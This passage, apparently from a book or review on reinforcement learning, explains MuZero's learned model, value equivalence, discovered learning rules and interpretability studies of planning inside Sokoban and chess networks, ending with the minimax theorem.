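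This reply is correct, and Marcus could accept it. He says defenders of innate structure often mean built-in ways of learning rather than built-in facts. He also points out that a completely blank learner is impossible, because every learner has to generalise from its experience somehow, and no method is best for all problems. "Without human knowledge" is accurate if the knowledge meant is knowledge of good play, but "blank slate" is accurate only if it means the same thing.

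How far the results carry over to other tasks remains in dispute. Marcus thinks they justify confidence about two-player games with a winner and a loser, no chance and no hidden information, and less confidence the more a task differs from them. Each trained network can also play only one game on one size of board, whereas a person who knows Go can switch to a smaller board, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game.

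The evidence goes against one of his more specific predictions, that a system able to handle both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone. MuZero handles both, and in one important respect it has less built in than AlphaZero, because its search doesn't contain the rules. It still matched AlphaZero's strength in Go, chess and shogi. Some of its settings do differ between the two kinds of game. For example, it uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, where it also needs extra layers to shrink the screen images.

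Marcus also thought that tree search was of little value in Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in *Ms. Pac-Man* by training a version of their network with a standard model-free method and no search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. Marcus was wrong about Atari, but the result supports his main argument, because he considered tree search the most important piece of built-in machinery.

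### Replacing the learning rule

The last row of the table is the learning rule, which people designed for all four programs. In AlphaGo Zero, it is the loss that training reduces. Researchers usually find such rules through theory, intuition and a lot of trial and error, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025; project page *disco rl*, accompanying a paper in *Nature*) had a program find one.

In this method, a second neural network, the *meta-network*, replaces the human-written loss. It determines how the learning program's policy and predictions should change, using those predictions and the rewards the program receives. Some of the predictions have no fixed meaning, so the program can come to predict anything that helps it learn, whereas an ordinary program predicts values because a person decided they would be useful.

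The meta-network begins with random weights, so the first learning rule is useless. The researchers let a large population of programs learn with it, each in its own environment, and measure how well they perform. They then calculate which changes to the meta-network would have improved that performance, apply them, and repeat. They can use the finished rule to train new programs on tasks that were not used to discover it.

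The first rule, Disco57, came from programs playing the standard set of 57 Atari games. A reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that the rule achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier human-designed rules. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. The result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers developed the rule on the same 57 games.

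The tests on other tasks are better evidence. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 without changes to ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and to DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both sets to the discovery process, which produced a second and stronger rule, Disco103. They also tried both rules on the survival game *Crafter*, the dungeon game *NetHack* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. They describe the results across these benchmarks as better than or competitive with the leading methods. They also found that some of the free predictions had come to predict large rewards, and others how uncertain the policy would soon be.

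This is a considerable advance on the first attempts. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented a learning rule found by training only on toy problems. The rule also worked on Atari games, but the paper described its performance there only as "non-trivial".

Even when a system uses a discovered learning rule, people still choose the rewards, the environments and the design of the networks. They also wrote the procedure that improves the meta-network, and that procedure is itself a learning rule. People now design the process that finds the rule instead of the rule itself, and one such design can serve many different tasks.

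Li, Schultz and Hennes (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms With Large Language Models*, use AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on large language models, to invent new learning algorithms for games in which players can't see everything. This relieves human experts of much of the trial and error. But language models learn from human writing, which presumably includes many papers about reinforcement learning, so using them brings human knowledge back into the process.

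## Planning with a learned model of the environment

AlphaZero can look ahead only because its programmers gave it the rules. In robotics or industrial control, nobody can write down complete rules for what happens next. A program can instead learn a model that predicts the next observation, such as the next screen of a video game. Before MuZero, programs that planned this way did much worse on Atari games than the best model-free programs. Predicting whole screens takes a lot of computation, and most of the pixels make no difference to the choice of action. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore gave MuZero a model that predicts only the rewards, values and move probabilities that its search uses.

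### Three functions and a hidden state

MuZero's three linked networks each compute one function. The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, which is a block of numbers:

s⁰ = h(recent observations)

In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari, they are the last 32 screens and the last 32 joystick actions, which are included because an action doesn't always have a visible effect.

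The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

Here k is the number of imagined moves, so s³ is the hidden state after three. This function replaces the game rules that AlphaZero uses.

The *prediction function* f gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position:

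(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

To choose a move, MuZero applies h once to the real situation and then runs a search much like AlphaZero's. Each simulation runs g and f at most once each. In Atari, where the player scores points during play, the search adds the predicted rewards along a path to the value at its end. It then rescales these totals to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest found in the tree so far, so that one selection rule works for games with very different scores.

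The search can include illegal moves, and it can continue after a game has ended. Illegal moves cause little trouble, because they never occur in the training games and the network soon gives them very low probabilities. Training treats the end of a game as a state that lasts forever, so the network should keep predicting the same result however far the search runs past the end.

The hidden state does not have to resemble the board. In Go, it consists of 256 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, a shape that suits convolutional layers, but training does not require any of these grids to show where the stones are. Two training runs could produce systems that play equally well but whose hidden states have no obvious similarity.

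### Training over five imagined steps

Suppose the training procedure picks the position just before move 41 of a stored game of Go. It applies h to the board positions up to that point, and then applies g five times, using moves 41 to 45 as the players actually made them. The networks do not receive the boards that resulted from these moves. At the start and after each step, the procedure compares the predictions with the record of the game. The loss is

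l = Σ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over k = 0 to 5. There are three targets:

- For the policy pᵏ, the target is the set of probabilities that the search produced at that move.
- For the value vᵏ, it is the final result.
- For the reward rᵏ, it is the reward that actually arrived.

Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward term for board games, which have no rewards before the end. An Atari game can last half an hour, so they calculated its value targets without waiting for the end. Each target is the sum of the next ten rewards, with a discount of 0.997 per step, plus the search's estimate of the value after those ten steps, multiplied by 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97.

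No term in the loss compares a hidden state with a board, so g learns only through the predictions that depend on it. Suppose move 42 captures five stones. The capture changes which moves are good at move 43, and probably also who wins. If the hidden state doesn't reflect the capture, the predictions from move 43 on will be poor, and training will adjust g to improve them. In this way g can learn how captures work, at least as far as they matter to good play.

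### Value equivalence

In a simple example, a program can move left or right along a corridor of five squares with a coin on square 5. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the coin, which ends the task. A lamp goes on or off at random at every step. A full description of the situation includes both the program's square and whether the lamp is on, so there are eight states in which the program still has a choice to make.

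If only the coin earns a reward, the policy of always walking right, with a discount of 0.9, gives squares 1 to 4 the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, whether the lamp is on or off. A model with four states and no lamp predicts all of these values correctly, and a program that plans with it will walk straight to the coin.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. They start with a single step of lookahead. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the lookahead replaces the number for state s with

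(T v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. T is the *Bellman operator* of the policy, and many planning methods work by applying it again and again. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it produces the same result as the environment for every policy in the one set and every function in the other.

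As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify. When they include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model does. For example, one function is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. From square 1, the true lookahead for this function gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but a model in which the lamp always stays on gives 0.9. That model fails the test, even though finding the coin doesn't require this function.

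Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid the problem by dropping arbitrary functions. A model only has to give the correct value of every policy in the set, which is the return the policy would get in the real environment. It can treat the lamp in any way, provided the lamp doesn't affect these values.

This condition excludes some policies, such as one that walks right when the lamp is on and left when it is off. On square 4, that policy earns 1 if the lamp is on and at most 0.81 if it is off, and a model without a lamp can't predict the difference. The exclusion doesn't matter in the corridor, because the best policy there ignores the lamp.

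Grimm and colleagues also prove that any policy that is optimal in a model is optimal in the environment if the model gives the correct values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. This holds even if the model is wrong about much else. The guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

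A model that ignores irrelevant details can also be smaller. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues tested models of limited size on three simple tasks. The tasks were finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained some models for value equivalence and others, as is conventional, to predict the next state. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the size limit was strict. However, the details such a model leaves out depend on the reward, so a model without the lamp would be useless to a program whose reward later depended on the lamp.

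The theory applies only loosely to MuZero. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in its values. But MuZero trains on games it plays using its own search, and these cover only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. The guarantee about optimal planning therefore doesn't apply, and only experiments can show how good the model is for play unlike its training games.

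### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although its network did less computation per position in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may store the results of earlier computation, so that each further step deepens the analysis of the position.

MuZero also learned to play 57 Atari games, with separate training for each game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%. The best earlier program, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%. MuZero used about half as many frames of play as R2D2 and did better in 42 of the 57 games. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, learned from about a hundredth as much data by rerunning the search on old positions with the latest network. Its median was 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier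 program with the same amount of data.

A score above 100% means that a program outscored a human tester, who was not a champion, so it isn't enough to show that the program is superhuman. MuZero also did worse than the tester in six games, which the medians don't show. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get many actions right before earning any points, it scored 0. A search guided by predicted rewards presumably helps little when the program has never found a reward.

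Longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. Its Go network had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. When Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed it up to ten seconds, it kept improving and matched AlphaZero's search with the true rules. In Atari, the improvement flattened out near 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training. MuZero even played Atari well with a single simulation, choosing moves from the policy network alone.

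### Where the model goes wrong

If MuZero's model were value equivalent in the full sense, it could evaluate any policy, including ones that MuZero never tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three tasks with deterministic rules, where the model's predictions could be compared with what really happens. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks.

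The models were not fully accurate even about the agents' own behaviour. Their errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even though He and colleagues tested no more steps than were used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in *Breakout*).

The models were worse still at predicting unusual behaviour. From each sampled state, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search won't find a better policy if the model can't recognise it as better. (*Breakout* showed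 less of this effect, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.)

He et al. next measured how much planning with these models improves play. They ran the search with the learned model and with the true one, each with and without the learned policy as a guide. They also removed the value network and judged positions by random play inside the model, so that any benefit had to come from the model or the policy.

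Without the policy as a guide, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. When guided by the policy and given enough simulations, it beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true model did. It never beat the policy alone in *Breakout*.

AlphaZero's policy saves time by directing the search to promising moves. MuZero's policy does this too, and it also seems to help by directing the search to moves whose outcomes the model can predict more accurately. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found smaller prediction errors along the paths that a policy-guided search explored than along those of an unguided one.

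Jinke He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's learned model supports only limited improvement through planning. They speculate that MuZero succeeds mainly because the model gives it a richer way to represent values and policies than a simple network would.

However, their test is hard for MuZero. Random play consists largely of the unlikely actions that the model predicts worst, and it ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, where the model had trained on ten. MuZero normally uses its value network instead of random play. With that network, search gave much better results than the raw policy throughout training in all three tasks. He and colleagues point out that some of this benefit may have come from the value network rather than the model. The experiment is good evidence that the model can't serve as a general simulator, but weaker evidence that it contributes little to MuZero's ordinary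 search.

### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's hidden states directly in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained small versions of it on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (where the first player to get five stones in a row wins), and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. They added a decoder to each version, a network trained to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state.

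In the two board games, the decoder recovered the stones accurately, even after a few imagined moves, but they were blurred after 20. Its Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In *Breakout*, it couldn't recover the ball even from the hidden state of the current screen.

These pictures don't show what an ordinary MuZero stores, because training the decoder together with the rest of the program pushed the hidden states towards a form it could decode. An object missing from the pictures may also still be represented in the hidden states. The *Breakout* agent averaged about 359 points, compared with about 30 for the human tester in Schrittwieser and colleagues' comparison, and it could hardly have done so without some information about the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out may have added little to the decoder's error.

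The Gomoku search trees are more informative because they show what the model does after a game has ended. In one example, Black completes five in a row and the search then simulates White completing five as well, but the predicted value still favours Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten simulated moves past the end. MuZero's training is meant to produce this, since it treats the end of a game as permanent, but it runs the model for only five steps at a time, about half the number for which the values stayed accurate.

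Guei and colleagues also asked how MuZero can play well when its predictions get worse with depth. In Go, a tree of 400 simulations was about 15 moves deep on average, three times as far ahead as the model is trained to predict. The values at that depth were unreliable, but some were too high and others too low, so much of the error canceled out when the search averaged them. In *Pong*, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed within a limited range.

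The effects of changing the number of simulations fit this explanation. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in *Pong*, which the agent had already mastered. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. They base that assumption on their own measurements, so the argument shows only that errors of this kind would be harmless.

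### A planner or a way to train a policy

These results can be interpreted in two ways. One is that MuZero really plans, choosing good moves because its model lets it work out their consequences. The other is that planning is mainly a good way to train a policy, and the trained policy then accounts for most of MuZero's performance.

The best evidence comes from the experiments in which Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helps most during training. On a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the complete program, the median scores across eight tasks were:

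| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to compute the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

In the final test, search made a large difference only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm. Search trees that went only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and *Sokoban*.

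An inaccurate model can't be the main reason search added so little in the other tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator in the final test, the median score rose by only about 2 percentage points. The trained policies were probably already close to the best that search could find. The score more than doubled in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but there the simulator gave the search information a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

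They also tried a search that expands every action without using the policy as a guide. Scores collapsed even with the true simulator, so the cause was not the model but the value network, which had learned little about the situations that follow actions the agent rarely takes. He et al. had removed the value network and found the same weakness in the model. The model and the value network are both reliable mainly near the agent's usual behaviour, and the policy keeps the search there.

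The training reading is therefore right about most of these tasks, but planning still matters. Without the full search in training, the median agent reached less than half of the complete program's score. This gap came from using the learned model to look further ahead. He et al.'s suggestion that the model mainly provides a richer representation can't easily explain it, since even the weakest version in the table had a learned model.

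In Go, the evidence favours the view that MuZero uses its model to plan. If the model were only an aid to training, a search 100 times longer than those in training should not keep making MuZero stronger, let alone match a search that uses the true rules. The study by He and colleagues did not test any board games, and Hamrick and colleagues' Go agent was far from superhuman, winning 72% of its games against a program of strong amateur level, so neither study gives much reason to doubt the result for full-size Go. It also makes sense that search helps more in Go than in the other tasks, because a single reply can reverse the result and no policy network can store the right answer for every position, which nearly always leaves a search something to find.

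Hamrick and colleagues used a simplified *Pac-Man* game to test whether planning helps agents cope with new situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on unfamiliar ones. Planning with the learned model helped only slightly, and very long searches lowered scores. Planning with the true simulator helped more, particularly for agents trained on few mazes, but even with the simulator, agents still scored far below one trained directly on the new mazes. The policy and the value network had learned which situations were promising only in the old mazes, and exact predictions of what each action would do did not make up for this.

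## Planning inside a network that runs no search program

AlphaGo Zero and MuZero plan with a search procedure that people wrote. AlphaGo Zero's network still played strong Go without the search, and MuZero played Atari games well with almost no search. The networks may simply have learned to recognise good moves. But a network could also work out some of a move's consequences within its own layers, which would be planning even though nobody had written a search for it.

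The difficulty is in telling when a network does this, because planning and looking up a stored number can lead to the same move, as in the noughts and crosses example. Researchers therefore use three tests:

1. The system does better when it has extra time to compute before acting, even though it receives no new information.
2. Researchers can read its future moves from the numbers inside the network.
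3. When researchers change those numbers, the system follows a different plan.

None of these three tests is enough alone to show that a network plans. Extra time might help for some reason other than planning, the network might contain information that it never uses, and changing its internal numbers might just break it. If a network passes all three, its behavior is much harder to explain without planning.

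### Probes and patches

When a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers, called *activations*, for later layers to use. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether a box will be pushed up. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the weights for "up" are (1, 2) and the activations are (3, −1), the score for "up" is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The probe picks the answer with the highest score.

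A powerful probe might solve the puzzle by itself, so researchers keep it small. They also train a second probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. If the second probe does nearly as well, researchers can conclude little about the network from the first result.

Even a very accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers can add the probe's weights to the activations. In the example, the activations become (4, 1) and the score for "up" rises from 1 to 6. If the network represents an upward push in this way, it should now act as if the box will go up.

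In *activation patching*, which doesn't need a probe, researchers run the network on two almost identical inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, those activations carried information that affected the output.

### More time before the first move

Most of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable.

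Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. It learned from rewards alone, without a search or a separate model of the game. The network does have two features that suit planning. It runs its three layers three times before every move, and its memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square.

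The network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for I2A, a program with a built-in component for simulating future moves. When Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its results on a harder set of levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve when it was made to wait.

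To find out why the extra time helps, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of the same design (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, it would otherwise push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

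The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1 points. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and about three quarters of the early ones disappeared when the researchers forced six idle steps at the start. When they replaced each circle with a pause of the same length, the network made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to have mattered mainly because they gave the network more time to compute.

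### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the other two tests in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their probes predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. Each probe takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

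The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes an early route runs into an obstacle and a longer one replaces it, or two boxes swap targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

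To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They edited one layer at a time, on 200 levels of each kind:

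| Purpose of the edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque and colleagues got weaker results on ordinary difficult levels, even though they used a more precise editing method. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed what happened in 49.3% of cases. Many failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the success rate was 82.5%. Edits to the player's route succeeded in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

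The contrast with the 90% or more in the table probably arises because Bush and colleagues designed their levels to give the player a free choice between two paths. In an ordinary level, the player's path depends largely on which box has to move next, so editing the path but not the plan for the boxes gives the network contradictory information. When the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan, which suggests that it keeps recomputing the plan as it plays.

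### How the routes grow

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network keeps a list of numbers for each square, and a *channel* is the board-sized grid formed by the numbers at one position in every list. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

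Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and a target is at the right end. Weights that detect boxes activate the box-right channel on the box's square. Another set of weights, a *kernel*, then activates the same channel one square further right, where the box would be after a push. Repeating this extends the route along the corridor, while other kernels extend it backwards from the target until the two parts meet. Weaker kernels add turns. The weights encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square, which the network learned without anyone programming it in.

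Walls produce negative numbers. If a route runs into a wall, the kernels carry these numbers back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop. When two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To check this account, the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps. The number of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

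It is less clear whether this is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes, and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network did this, but had low confidence in that result. The later work shows something in between, because partial routes do compete, but only square by square, and the network does not score complete plans by length.

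In one experiment, researchers started the network with two routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer route. It chose the shorter one when the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two. In normal play, the network tends to take short routes because they usually connect first.

### Where the plan breaks down

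The original network accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the edge walls. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage with a simpler one that works on boards of any size. Without further training of the main network, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, a modest extension beyond the training levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that were within the original size.

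It also failed on some large levels that are easy to solve. On boards with a single long zigzag corridor, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much extra time it had. The 2025 work explains that the activations weaken as a route gets longer, and the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had never required stronger activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, and the network solved zigzag corridors of up to 25 by 25. This is good evidence for their explanation, since they used it to find the fix. But the plan faded again on much larger boards, and increasing the weights further could leave it stuck in a loop. An ordinary search program would follow the corridor to the end if it had enough time and memory.

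Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. The network probably combines the route-building mechanism with rules of thumb that nobody has identified yet.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search, like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. The policy network alone has a rating above 2,600 on the chess server Lichess. It is a transformer, a design in which many *attention heads* move information between parts of the input, in this case the 64 squares of the board. The network chooses a move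 in a single pass through 15 layers, so researchers can't give it more thinking time and have to get their evidence by reading and changing its activations.

In one puzzle from the study, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network's output, so that the test would target abilities the weaker network lacked. They then copied activations from the run on the altered board into the run on the original, one square at a time.

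In the tenth layer, patching the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% only to about 37%. This comparison leaves out the altered square and the square of the first move, which obviously matter.

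Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. Setting that connection to zero, just one of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

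The puzzles were far from typical positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also examined only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives.

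Jenner and colleagues had looked as far as the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh, although the probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh. He also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if the network were weighing both.

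Other results fit pattern recognition better. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured a sacrificed piece and the next move went to a different square, especially when checkmate followed. It mattered much less in other positions. A tree search would depend on the opponent's reply in every line. But patching the square of that reply had no significant direct effect when it differed from the squares of the other moves, although probes could find some information about the reply. Cruz concludes that he can't tell true planning from "sophisticated pattern matching".

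Pattern recognition and look-ahead may not be fully separate. The chess network Leela could have learned a pattern such as "sacrifice here, then checkmate there", which covers several moves and so includes some look-ahead. The Sokoban network's rules are more general because it can combine the same small steps into new routes on new boards, which makes it the clearer case of planning.

### Learning from rewards or from another program's search

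Leela's network was trained to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier version of Leela ran while playing, so it did not learn to look ahead from rewards alone. Its look-ahead may be a compressed imitation of a search algorithm that people wrote.

In *Grandmaster-level chess without search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer to reproduce a chess engine's evaluations of positions. The transformer plays without a search program, but the engine had searched those positions to produce the training data. Jenner and colleagues describe the network as similar to Leela's in architecture and strength, and they suggest that it may have learned some internal look-ahead too. Its strong play doesn't show whether it did, because a network could learn to predict the result of a search without doing any of the search itself.

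The main evidence that planning can arise from reward alone therefore comes from Sokoban. This evidence is good because the network passes all three tests and had no search results to copy. But its designers gave it a memory shaped like the board and repeated computation before each move, and both features suit a game where every push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified *Pac-Man* game and in a Sokoban network of another design, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

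### A plan without a motive

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call the Sokoban network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term for a trained system that pursues its own goals through internal reasoning. The term attributes goals to the network, which it could have without having motives. They point out that the planning mechanism doesn't exactly match the reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the stored routes don't record their length.

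A plan is a sequence of actions. It specifies how a box will reach a target, but not why a system would care whether it does. A satellite navigation system finds a route, and finds another when a road is closed, without wanting to arrive. These studies used probes to detect future moves and didn't test for anything like curiosity or fear. The results therefore can't rule out a motive, but they give no reason to believe in one.

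The rewards are enough to explain the network's circling, which Taufeeque and colleagues call "pacing", without assuming that the network is nervous, as a person pacing before a difficult decision might be. Solving a level earns 10 points and each step loses 0.1, so a few wasted steps are worthwhile if they make a solution more likely. The researchers tested this by training new networks that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. These networks delayed for about as many steps as the original, but stood still for more of them.

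## When self-play is enough to reach strong play

Unlike Sokoban, Go has an opponent, and human opponents differ in their knowledge, fears and favorite tricks. AlphaGo Zero learned nothing about these differences and still became stronger than any human player, which was possible because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In a game that requires cooperation, a program that has learned nothing about people may play very well with a copy of itself but badly with a person.

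### Why the opponent's psychology can be left out

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. A player who knows the opponent well might gamble on the rook, while one who knows nothing about the opponent can compare the worst cases and take the pawn.

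A *maximin* strategy is one with the best possible worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always shows rock has a worst case of −1. A player who picks each option with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee a higher average, because the opponent can do the same.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has this kind of balance. His minimax theorem, informally, is that the best average result one player can guarantee is also the lowest to which the other player can hold them:

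max over π₁ of min over π₂ of R(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of R(π₁, π₂)

Here R is the first player's average result, and the strategies π₁ and π₂ may include random choices. Both sides of the equation equal v, the value of the game. The first player can guarantee at least v, and the second player at least −v. Someone who takes each seat equally often and plays a maximin strategy in both therefore averages at least (v − v)/2 = 0 against any opponent. A pair of maximin strategies is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

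The guarantee is only against losing, so a player may win less than it could. Against someone who always shows rock, a player who chooses at random only breaks even, while paper would win every round. In most games, though, an opponent's mistakes help even a player who didn't foresee them. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), a program expects the human to reply well and picks a branch that would then be worth 3 points. The human replies badly, and the program gets 7.

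Trained programs only approximate an equilibrium, so they can still have weaknesses, and people have found some in Go programs. The guarantee also disappears with a third player. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and average 0. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, loses 1 per round on average. That player could avoid the loss by learning the others' habit and showing heads too.

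### An opponent of the right strength

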